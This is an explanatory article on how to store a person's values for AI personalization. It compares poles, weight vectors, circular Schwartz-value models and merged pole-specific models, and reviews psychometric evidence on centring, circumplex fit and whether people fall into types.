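# How to represent a person's values for AI personalization: poles, continuous dimensions or context-dependent mixtures

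## What it means to store a person's values for an AI model

Personalization in AI means fitting a system's output to the individual who uses it. A chatbot can remember that a user is vegetarian or prefers British spelling, and for many requests that is enough. Advice is harder to personalize. Sensible people disagree about whether to leave a steady job or report a colleague, partly because they care about different things. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values.

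A system that takes such differences into account needs a value representation, which is a stored form of the user's values that a language model uses to answer, or that a second model uses to score answers. The crudest form is a pole, which places the user at one end of an opposition, such as traditional or secular. A weight vector is a list of numbers, one for each named value. A written profile describes the person in ordinary language. A user embedding is also a list of numbers, but a system learns it from the user's choices, and nobody decides in advance what each number means. In a context-dependent mixture, the weights change with the question.

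### Values and preferences

A value is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that a person uses to judge many situations. This breadth separates a value from an attitude towards one particular thing. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter to someone at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. *Understanding values* (2022), by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, adds that people rank their values by importance and that the ranking characterizes them as individuals. Many AI studies borrow Schwartz's list of basic values.

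A preference is narrower than a value. It is a choice of one option over another in a particular case. Someone who takes a freelance contract over a salaried post shows a preference, but the choice alone doesn't reveal whether she wanted the independence, the money or the shorter commute. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value as what a person considers important, a belief as what she views as true, and a preference as what she selects over something else.

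Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, often treats preferences as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found this in 82% of the papers it surveyed. The main objection comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference is mathematically just an ordering of two options. It can represent a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement, but it never includes the reason. Without the reason, a system has little basis for judging a new option. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that preferences mix values indiscriminately with other signals. Consistent with this, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that people seldom mention values when they explain why they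 chose one chatbot answer over another.

However, preferences are easy to collect, since a click is enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring functions researchers fit to preferences are useful because they are compact, whereas a full list of someone's comparisons would take up enormous space and still give little guidance in a new case. According to Schwartz, a value influences action only when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context, so a system that stores "independence: high" still has to work out which questions independence bears on. It seems sensible to treat preferences as evidence for a hypothesis about the values behind them, and to keep that hypothesis if it predicts choices the system has not yet seen.

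### Pluralistic alignment and its three modes

Standard training fits a model to something like the average rater. Pluralistic alignment is work on making AI systems serve people whose values differ, instead of that one average user. The usual framing comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, who define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

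- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in politics for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model takes a question together with an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

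*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies three kinds of pluralistic alignment to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer covers the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping them as they are. A steered answer might argue consistently from the condition that access for people with limited mobility comes first. If a population split 50, 30 and 20 percent over the three positions, a distributional model would reproduce that split.

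The roadmap includes some evidence that ordinary alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after this training with survey answers from several countries, using a distance measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese respondents grew from 0.33 to 0.51, and nearly all the other models they tested changed in the same direction.

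Personalization is closest to the steerable mode, with one person's values as the attribute. Whether it counts as pluralism depends on the definition. The roadmap lists customization as an important application of steering, while Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a neighbouring field, because predicting one user well does not show that a system represents disagreement among many. Their warning that steering can move a model far from its default answer without bringing it closer to the target also applies to individuals. For example, an assistant that learns a user values tradition and starts recommending arranged marriages has responded to the information, but may not have matched the user's views. Evaluations therefore have to compare the model's answers with independent evidence of what the person thinks.

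### Writing and reading a stored value

It helps to think of a value representation as a code that one process writes and another reads. Either process can lose information that the other handles well.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, built a system of this kind. One language model, the encoder, takes a sample of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model, the decoder, uses the description to predict how the same person rated other items. Because the encoder had no access to those items, the decoder's accuracy measures how much the description captures about the person.

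A system can learn a user's values from a model that reads her past choices, from the user telling it what matters to her, or from a questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a standard questionnaire with 57 items. Each item describes a person, and the respondent marks on a scale from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to herself. Averaging the answers gives scores on 19 values.

A person's questionnaire answers can differ from the values a model infers from their chats. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 20 participants texted a chatbot for a month, and a model then predicted their questionnaire answers from the chats. The predictions agreed moderately with the participants' answers but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. It isn't clear which source is more accurate, since the questionnaire records how people see themselves and the chats cover only what happened to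 come up. The sample was also small. Still, a system that learned users' values from chat alone would apparently represent them as somewhat more independent-minded than they think they are.

The simplest way to apply stored values is prompting, in which the system includes them in the text the model receives with the question. Activation steering adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Researchers compute the vector from the difference between the activations produced by two sets of texts, one that expresses the value strongly and one that doesn't. Preference fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the kind of answer people chose and less likely to write the kind they rejected. It can train the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, or it can first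 use the pairs to train a reward model and then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried all three readers on the same stored profiles and found that it also matters how much of the profile the reader is given. A prompt with only the two values most relevant to the question for that user produced better-matched answers than a prompt with all nineteen.

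### How a reward model turns choices into scores

A reward model scores answers, and it learns to do so by predicting which of two answers people prefer. The usual method rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out as follows. Give each answer a score $r$. The probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is then

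$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job. Answer A encourages her to leave and has a score of 2. Answer B advises her to stay and has a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, that she prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 0 gives 0.5.

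Training uses the person's choices to improve the model's scores, which start out poor. For each pair of answers, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person picked. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. The training procedure adjusts the model to make the average penalty small over many thousands of pairs.

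When the pairs come from many people and 73 of 100 users pick A, the best-fitting gap is very nearly 1, the same as for a single user who picks A 73% of the time. If the users split 50 to 50, the best gap is 0, which is also the right gap for two answers that everyone finds equally good. A reward model that knows only the question and the answers therefore can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. To do so, it needs another input that identifies whose choice it is predicting, and a value representation can serve as that input.

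### One user and six things to carry

The formats are easier to compare using one invented user, Hanne. She puts independence first in her own career but rule-following first in matters of law. She will not trade a friend's privacy for any benefit. She likes moderately blunt advice, at about 6 on a scale from 0 (very soft) to 10 (brutal). She also rates both tradition and novelty highly. She keeps her grandparents' holidays strictly, and every year she takes up something she has never tried.

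Nothing about Hanne is strange, yet each of these facts is one that some format will drop.

| What a format may fail to carry | Where it shows in Hanne | An answer that gets her wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Independence comes first in her career, ahead of other things she also values | Gives a minor concern of hers the same weight as independence |
| Dislike as well as liking | Harsh advice puts her off; it does more than fail to please | Turns harsh, because the record lists only what she likes |
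| A preferred middle | Bluntness of about 6 out of 10 | Bluntness of 9, on the theory that more is better |
| Refusal to trade | A friend's privacy | Suggests she mention a friend's illness to win a large favour |
| High regard for opposed values | Tradition and novelty | Tells her to skip the family holiday, since she likes new things |
| Reversal between situations | Independence first in her career, rules first in law | Proposes a daring reading of the tax code, since she values independence |

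Degree matters to people. Yun and colleagues' participants were most willing to accept a model's imitation of them when it matched how strongly they would say something, as well as what they would say. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) includes degree in its definition of steering. A request names a value and an intensity, and the model succeeds if the measured intensity of its answer is close to the one requested. The target can be in the middle of a scale, which helps represent Hanne's taste in bluntness. A single weight can't represent a target in the middle. If an answer's score is its bluntness times a weight, a positive weight ranks a bluntness of 9 above 6, and a negative weight ranks 2 above 6.

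Low priority is easy to mistake for dislike. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's profiles, a negative score means only that a value ranks below the person's own average, so someone can score negative on power without disliking it. Low scores are still useful, because the model's answers matched a user better when Poole and Jahanbakhsh told it which relevant values the user cared little about.

Hanne treats privacy as what Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call a protected value, one that resists trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They propose that such values come from rules about action, so people object to taking part in a transaction whatever its consequences. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in their roadmap that most of machine learning is incompatible with the view that some values can't be traded. But refusing to trade values is different from being unable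 to compare options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss people who face two options so unlike each other that neither seems better. A single score misrepresents these people because it ranks the options anyway. Hanne can rank her options, because she always puts privacy first. A strict order of priority would represent this, and so would a constraint that rules out certain answers before any scoring starts; Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention both. However, people who declare a value untouchable sometimes relent when the violation is small or unlikely, so a stored refusal may be stricter than the person would be in practice.

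A person can also value both tradition and novelty without contradiction. Schwartz places them on opposite sides of his scheme, but he also says that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Hanne does this. If a format puts the two values at opposite ends of one scale, she lands in the middle, alongside people who care about neither.

Her reversal between career and law has two possible explanations. Her ranking of values may change, so that rules matter more to her once a law is involved. In that case, the writer has to record the situation along with the value. Or her ranking may stay fixed, and legal questions make rules more relevant than independence. One stored profile is then enough, provided the reader can judge which values a question involves.

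## The circle of values and how psychologists score it

Both explanations of Hanne's reversal assume that she has a ranking of values. AI studies borrow the list of values from Schwartz's theory, but the theory also arranges them on a circle, so that a person's regard for one value is evidence about her regard for the rest. If the theory holds, a system that learns a user prizes tradition can guess, without asking, that she cares less about excitement. That guess would be wrong for Hanne, so it matters how common people like her are.

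### Why the values form a circle

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, traces values to three requirements of human survival: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and holding groups together. Every society faces all three, so he expects people everywhere to recognize the resulting values.

Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with values that one act can often serve together side by side, and values that obstruct each other, which one act can rarely serve together, far apart. For example, moving abroad alone at nineteen serves both stimulation, Schwartz's name for excitement and novelty, and self-direction, the freedom to think and choose for oneself. The move does little for tradition or security, and probably sets both back. The order around the circle is power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction,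 universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security and then power again.

These ten values fall into four larger groups. A newer version of the theory splits six of the ten into narrower values and adds two new ones, for a total of nineteen.

| Group | Ten-value version | What the nineteen-value version changes |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Splits self-direction into thought and action |
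| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Splits power into dominance over people and control of resources |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Splits security into personal and societal, and conformity into obeying rules and not upsetting people |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care for people close to oneself), universalism (care for all people and nature) | Splits benevolence into dependability and caring, and universalism into concern, nature and tolerance |
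| On a border between groups | Hedonism | Adds face (protecting one's public image) and humility |

Openness to change lies opposite conservation, because independence and novelty conflict with order and restraint. Self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence, because a person's own success and dominance conflict with the welfare of others. Schwartz also describes two contrasts that run diagonally to these. The first separates values that mainly concern personal outcomes from those that mainly concern social ones. The second separates values that express growth, such as self-direction, from those that express self-protection, such as security.

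The circle is supposed to be continuous, with each value shading into its neighbours. The boundaries are conventions, and researchers may draw as many as are useful, but the number they choose affects how much detail a profile holds. Someone who obeys every law but doesn't mind upsetting people has two quite different scores in the nineteen-value version and a single, middling score for conformity in the ten-value version. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of merging values by trying to predict people's ages from their values, using answers from 80,814 people who had taken an online quiz that matched them with Star Wars characters. Merged values gave significantly less accurate predictions than the twenty single items, partly because items that belong to the same value sometimes changed with age in different directions.

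### From ratings to a profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents compare themselves with described people. Examples include a man to whom freedom to choose what he does is important and a woman to whom obeying all the laws is important (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*). Schwartz says people can recognize their values this way even if they have never put them into words. He deliberately leaves particular settings out of his questionnaires, though he allows that a person's priorities at work or with family may vary around their general ones.

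In the 57-item version, each of the nineteen scores is the average of three items. The 21-item version in the European Social Survey has two items per value, except for universalism, which has three. The lowest number on its printed scale, 1, means "very much like me", so GESIS, a German institute for social science data, recommends inverting the answers before averaging them.

The next step is centring, in which the researcher subtracts each person's own average rating from all her scores. Take two people and, to keep it short, three values:

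| | Security | Tradition | Stimulation | Own average | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Person B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1, 0, −1 |

After centring, A and B have identical scores. Yet A said security was very much like her and even stimulation was somewhat like her, while B said his top value was only a little like him. Centring preserves their priorities but removes information about how much each of them cares about values overall.

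Psychologists accept this loss for two reasons. First, some people tend to agree with any questionnaire item, a habit known as acquiescence, and centring removes its effect on the average. Second, Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure relative importance. Someone deciding whether to move abroad has to weigh novelty against security, and her average rating doesn't help her choose.

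However, centring removes almost exactly the largest single difference between respondents. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared each person's average rating, which centring subtracts, with the first principal component of the ratings in six samples. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the ten value scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. It accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variation and correlated with the average rating at between 0.978 and 0.995.

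It is less clear whether that difference means anything. Borg and Bardi's largest sample was the 2012 European Social Survey, with 54,673 adults in 29 countries. People with a higher average rating reported a stronger sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22), felt more positive about themselves (0.24), and had more energy (0.17) and better health (0.14). The average was more weakly correlated with how often they met friends (0.09) or attended religious services (0.07). Borg and Bardi suggest that it partly measures how much values guide a person's life at all. All these correlations are small, and a habit of agreeing could explain some of them, since two of the well-being questions used a scale from "disagree" to "agree". But the questions about health and energy didn't, so that habit is unlikely to explain all the correlations, though general cheerfulness still might.

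Centring also changes what a correlation means. People who rated tradition highly reported slightly worse health (a correlation of −0.10). With centred ratings the correlation was −0.22, but a high centred score for tradition also means low scores for other values, such as stimulation, and the poorer health may be associated with those low scores. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre. The manual for the 57-item questionnaire, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), recommends it for some analyses and not for others. An AI system doesn't have to choose in the same way, because it can store both the centred scores and the average with one extra number per user.

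### A whole profile in three numbers

If the circle held strictly for one person, her scores would rise and fall smoothly around it, with a single peak and a single trough on the opposite side. A cosine curve has that shape. *Introduction to SSM Analysis*, a tutorial on circular models in general, fits such a curve to a set of scores. Applied to values, the formula is

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + \text{amplitude} \times \cos(\text{person's angle} - \text{value's angle}).$$

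The value's angle is its position on the circle, which is the same for everyone. The person's angle is where on the circle her scores peak. The amplitude measures how sharply she distinguishes between values, and the mean is the average that centring removes.

In this example, openness to change is at 0°, self-transcendence at 90°, conservation at 180° and self-enhancement at 270°. A person with a mean of 4, an amplitude of 1.5 and an angle of 30° cares most about openness and next most about the welfare of others. Her score is 4 + 1.5 × cos 30°, or 5.30, for openness and 4 + 1.5 × cos 150°, or 2.70, for conservation.

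The scores 5.30 and 2.70 average to 4, her mean. This happens with every opposed pair, because the cosines of two opposite directions cancel. So if a person rates two opposed values equally, the model has to give both of them her mean score. Either she has no priorities, so her amplitude is zero, or her peak lies at right angles to both values, as it would for someone who cares mainly about other people and is lukewarm about both tradition and novelty. No choice of the three numbers can put both opposed values above her mean.

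Hanne's profile has that shape. Suppose her love of novelty and of tradition gives her a 6 for both openness and conservation, and she scores 4 on the other two groups:

| | Openness | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Best-fitting mean | Best-fitting amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 30° | 5.30 | 4.75 | 2.70 | 3.25 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Hanne | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
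| Someone with no priorities | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Hanne's scores have two peaks and the curve has only one, so the best fit is a flat line at 5, which represents her as someone to whom everything matters equally. The last person in the table gets the same line, but it matches his scores exactly and misses each of hers by a full point. A system that compressed profiles this way would also have to record the misfit, or keep the full list of scores for users like Hanne.

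In return, the compression lets a system estimate values it has never asked about. It also leaves fewer profiles to consider. *Archetypical value profiles in values research* points out that the circle permits only a limited number.

There is reasonable evidence for the wave shape, though most of it concerns whole populations. Schwartz expects anything related to values to correlate most highly with one value, with correlations falling in both directions around the circle. In Borg and Bardi's survey data, religiousness follows this pattern when ratings are centred. Its highest correlation is 0.30, with tradition. In one direction the correlation falls to 0.02 for benevolence, 0.01 for universalism, −0.13 for self-direction and −0.14 for stimulation. In the other it falls to 0.12 for conformity, 0.11 for security and −0.04 for both power and achievement. Both directions end at hedonism, with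 −0.18. *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models* (2017) reports an adequate to very good fit to a wave for two-thirds of the variables in the European Social Survey. But a smooth wave across thousands of people can arise even if many of them have profiles as lumpy as Hanne's.

### Maps of values and maps of people

In the 1970s the psychologist Milton Rokeach drew up a survey of 36 values for people to rank, half of them ultimate goals and half ways of behaving. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky started from that survey and found the circle as a pattern in data, using a form of multidimensional scaling.

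Multidimensional scaling turns a table of correlations into a map. The researcher first correlates the ratings of every pair of values across respondents, which gives 45 correlations for ten values. A program then places ten points on a plane, one for each value, and moves them until highly correlated values are close together and weakly correlated ones are far apart. In the usual version, only the order of the distances has to match the order of the correlations. A number called stress measures the remaining mismatch.

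A map of this kind plots values, not individual people. It can show that respondents who rate tradition higher than others do tend to rate stimulation lower than others do, but this describes differences between people, and personalization requires knowing how values relate within one person. In *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) argue that researchers have verified the circle mostly by comparing different people, which neglects significant parts of the structure.

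Unfolding is a related method that puts people on the map. It treats each person as an ideal point, the position she likes best, from which her liking falls off in every direction. (Hanne's taste in blunt advice works the same way, with an ideal point of 6 on a single scale.) The method first turns ratings into distances by subtracting them from the top of the scale, so a rating of 6 becomes a distance of 0 and a rating of 2 becomes a distance of 4. It then looks for positions that minimize

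$$\sum_{p}\sum_{v}\left(\delta_{pv} - b\, d_{pv}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta_{pv}$ is the distance that person $p$'s rating of value $v$ calls for, $d_{pv}$ is the distance between their points on the map, and $b$ sets the overall scale. Nothing in the formula forces the values onto a circle. If one appears, it is a finding.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz ran this test on centred ratings from five samples: two groups of university students in Britain, one in Iran, adults in the United States and a representative sample of 2,261 British residents. In all five, a flat map was enough to represent most of the people well. The values lay on a circle in largely the predicted order, and the people lay inside it.

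That is better evidence for a personal profile than correlations across a population. Still, unfolding produces one map for the whole sample, so the result shows that a single shared circle reproduces most people's ratings, not that each person's own answers form a circle, which ten scores could hardly reveal. Like the cosine curve, the map can only place Hanne in the middle, equally far from every value.

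When Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis without centring, the map needed a third dimension. The values still lay on an almost flat disc, but people with lower average ratings were farther from it, with correlations between −0.76 and −0.87. The third dimension captured little besides each person's average rating, which centring removes.

### Where the circle fits badly

Multidimensional scaling has a known bias towards circular pictures, which also calls for caution when testing for the circle inside language models. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, therefore used a stricter method. They specified mathematically how the correlation between two values should fall and then rise again as the angle between them increases, and tested that prediction on 318 tables of correlations from 251,239 people. Because the tables differed so much,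 the researchers first sorted them into eight clusters. Three clusters fitted the circle well, both statistically and in the order of the values. Two clearly failed because openness and self-enhancement merged on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other, leaving one opposition instead of the theory's two. In another cluster, all ten values crowded into one half of the circle, as would happen if a shared habit of answering had pushed every rating up or down together.

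Even in the three good clusters, values at opposite points of the circle had surprisingly weak correlations, which Steinmetz and colleagues estimated at between −0.20 and 0.04 after allowing for measurement error. So someone's high rating of tradition is little help in predicting her raw rating of stimulation. Acquiescence may be hiding a real conflict by raising both ratings, which is the explanation Steinmetz and colleagues lean towards. Or many people may care about both values, as Hanne does. Centring can't show which explanation is right, because it creates negative correlations by itself. Ten scores that must sum to zero correlate at about −0.11 on average even if the answers are random.

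The circle also changes shape between countries. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed 98 national samples from the European Social Survey and split the variation in people's answers into acquiescence, the contrast between personal and social values, and the contrast between growth and self-protection. The growth contrast accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008, and it was below 5% in some or all of the samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine. It was weaker in countries that were less developed economically and socially (its strength correlated 0.76 with the paper's development index), which flattened the circle into an ellipse. Acquiescence was also stronger in those countries, so some of the flattening may come from how people there answer questionnaires.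 Either way, a system that infers a user's views on security from her love of independence has weaker evidence if she is Turkish than if she is Austrian.

The Inglehart-Welzel map, a better-known picture of values, was designed for countries from the start. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey to place societies on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, participation and personal choice. Each point is a national average, and attitudes that go together across countries may not go together among people within a country. For example, secular countries could be more tolerant on average even though many devout people are tolerant and many unbelievers are not. The map is useful for comparing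 societies, but a user's country is weak evidence of her own position.

Neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. Schwartz reports that the 57-item questionnaire separated all nineteen values in 65% of samples. In 89% it separated at least seventeen and mixed up only one adjacent pair. The 21-item version separated all ten values in 79% of samples by multidimensional scaling, but Cieciuch and colleagues note that stricter factor analyses of the same questionnaire yielded only seven, with some neighbours merged. Individual scores also contain measurement error. Their average reliability across the nineteen values is 0.72, where 1 means no error, which implies a typical error of about half the normal spread between people. This error can average out over a thousand respondents but remains in a stored profile of one user, so small differences between her neighbouring values probably mean nothing.

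Finally, some people don't fit the circle however carefully a researcher records their values, and unfolding can measure how badly they fit. Someone who rates achievement high and power low, for example, gets a high misfit score because the two values are neighbours, so no point on the map is close to one and far from the other. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, computed such scores for 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from six countries and followed them for months or years. They chose young people because adults' values seldom change much.

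They calculated misfit, or stress, against both the exact theoretical circle and a looser map drawn from each sample's own answers. The looser map fit much better. Among the Polish adolescents, its stress was 0.16, compared with 0.23 for the theoretical circle and 0.25 for scrambled answers. The cosine model needs an angle for every value, and angles estimated from a population will probably work better than those taken from the textbook diagram.

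Young people whose values fitted the expected pattern badly at the start changed their values more afterwards. The correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40 for misfit with the sample's own map, and between 0.15 and 0.20 for misfit with the theoretical circle. Daniel and colleagues suggest that an incoherent set of values creates a tension that people resolve by changing. Careless answering could also explain the correlations, because someone who answers carelessly will fit the map badly and will also seem to change when her next answers differ from the first. A system can't distinguish the two explanations from a single questionnaire, but either is a reason to ask that user again sooner than it would ask someone whose profile fits.

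## Representing values as poles

When a system represents values as poles, it stores only which side of a line the user is on for each value or opposition. This leaves out much more than the small differences between a user's scores on neighbouring values, which are mostly measurement error and can be omitted with little loss.

A switch for values can be on/off or two-ended. An on/off switch covers one value, so a user can turn on both tradition and novelty. A two-ended switch makes the user choose between opposites, such as traditional and secular. Some products add a neutral position. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, each with the settings "more", "default" and "less". Those controls change the style of an answer, whereas a switch for a value would also change the advice.

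### Why switches are attractive

A user can set a switch quickly, without having to guess how a weight of 0.7 on security would change the answers she gets. She can also see how the system has classified her and reverse it if it is wrong. She can't easily set or check a user embedding, because she can't interpret its numbers. If she sets the switch herself, she also discloses only what she chooses to, whereas a system that infers her values has to read her conversations.

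Switches are also easy for developers to test. A developer can ask the same question with a switch in each position and check that the answer changes in the right direction. Nineteen switches form only 171 pairs, so developers can also check every pair for interference.

Training data is also easy to produce. A language model can be instructed to write one answer for each pole, and the instruction serves as the label, so nobody has to judge which pole each answer represents. EVALUESTEER, a test of whether reward models follow a user's stated profile, also pairs answers from opposite poles.

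### Merging models trained on opposite preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, built a whole personalization system out of poles. They chose three oppositions in style, which give eight possible users:

| Opposition | First pole | Second pole |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
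| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

For each pole, a language model wrote pairs of answers that followed the pole's instruction, and GPT-4 chose the answer in each pair that followed it better. The researchers added a neutral answer and a negative one to each comparison so that the reward model learned how closely an answer fit the pole. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a small, 7-billion-parameter language model for each of the six poles.

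When a user picks three poles, the system merges the three matching copies by averaging their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{user}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the full list of parameters in the first copy, and $w_1$ is that copy's share in the mixture. With equal shares, each parameter in the merged model is the average of that parameter's values in the three copies. The copies all start from the same model, so their average plausibly keeps some of each copy's behavior. The system can serve a combination of poles that it was not trained on.

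This saves a lot of work as the number of oppositions grows. Nineteen oppositions would require 38 copies, while a method that trains on every combination would have to cover 524,288. When Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, they had to train only two more copies. The main rival method, a single model trained on all the combinations with the user's poles in its prompt, had to be retrained on all sixteen.

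The merged models did fairly well. The researchers compared every pair of methods on 50 requests for each of the eight users. With GPT-4 as the judge, merging won 55% of its comparisons on average and the jointly trained model won 52%. With human judges, the jointly trained model won 59% and merging won 55%. Writing the three poles into the prompt of the untrained model won only 45% with human judges, but that result is dated, since current models follow several instructions at once far better than a small model from 2023.

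All eight users were simulated, and the judges checked whether each answer fitted the assigned poles. The experiment therefore shows that a system can apply such settings, but not whether they describe real people. Two of the poles were unfriendly answers and answers that only a PhD student could understand, which few people want.

### What a cut throws away

Nineteen on/off switches can represent 524,288 different people, but there are about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to rank nineteen values, so on average some 230 billion rankings share each combination of switches. If a user turns on both security and independence, the switches don't show which should take priority when the two conflict.

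A switch also discards degree. Suppose a value is normally distributed in the population and the system turns the switch on for everyone above the median. A user at the 51st percentile then has the same setting as one at the 99th, and the opposite setting to one at the 49th. The correlation between the full score and the switch is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80,$$

which is also the average distance from the mean, in standard deviations. If the value is linearly related to some choice, its correlation with that choice shrinks by the same factor. For example, if people's scores for independence correlate at 0.50 with how much they like advice to take risks, the switch correlates with it at only 0.40.

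A few more positions recover most of the loss. The table assumes that equally many people fall into each position.

| Positions per value | Possible profiles for 19 values | Correlation with the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 524,288 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.89 |
| 5 | 19 trillion | 0.94 |

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a model-training experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. One question was whether an answer was toxic, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers made three-point and binary versions of the same ratings and fine-tuned seven language models on each version. Another model then scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned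 models' output.

Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with two, and more than half of that difference came from adding the third point.

This evidence is indirect, because the participants rated answers, not their own values. The binary version also left out every neutral rating, so it may have done worse partly because it had less data. Still, the neutral ratings evidently contained useful information, which a representation with only two poles cannot record.

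Reducing a group's ratings to a single verdict worsened results even more. When Ali and colleagues replaced the separate ratings of each answer with the majority's view, toxicity fell by 0.158, compared with 0.242 when the ratings were kept separate. Averaging the ratings preserved nearly all of the reduction, at 0.229. A household or company that shares one set of switches would presumably have the same problem, since a three-to-two vote and a unanimous vote produce the same setting.

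### Do people come in kinds?

How much information is lost by sorting people into two poles depends on how they are distributed. If everyone were either strongly traditional or strongly secular, with nobody in between, recording only each person's pole would lose almost nothing. Biological sex comes close to this pattern, but height doesn't, because most people are near the middle.

Psychologists use taxometric methods to test whether people fall into two kinds or along a continuum. In one of these methods, the researcher ranks people by their answers to one question, such as how strictly they keep religious holidays. She then splits the ranking at many points in turn, each time comparing the people above the split with those below it on a second question, such as how much they defer to their elders. If there are two kinds of people, the difference peaks where the split separates them. If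 there is a continuum, a graph of the differences is shaped like a bowl.

Graphs of real data are messy, so researchers now compare them with graphs of simulated data, generated once with types and once with a continuum. Both simulations match the real data's sample size and correlations. An index from 0 to 1 summarizes which simulation fits better. Values below 0.45 favour a continuum, and values above 0.55 favour types.

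In *Dimensions over categories* (2020), Haslam, McGrath and colleagues collected 317 findings that used this index. About 76% favoured a continuum, 17% favoured types and 8% were ambiguous. Studies without the simulations had favoured types in 58% of cases, and Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of those types were spurious.

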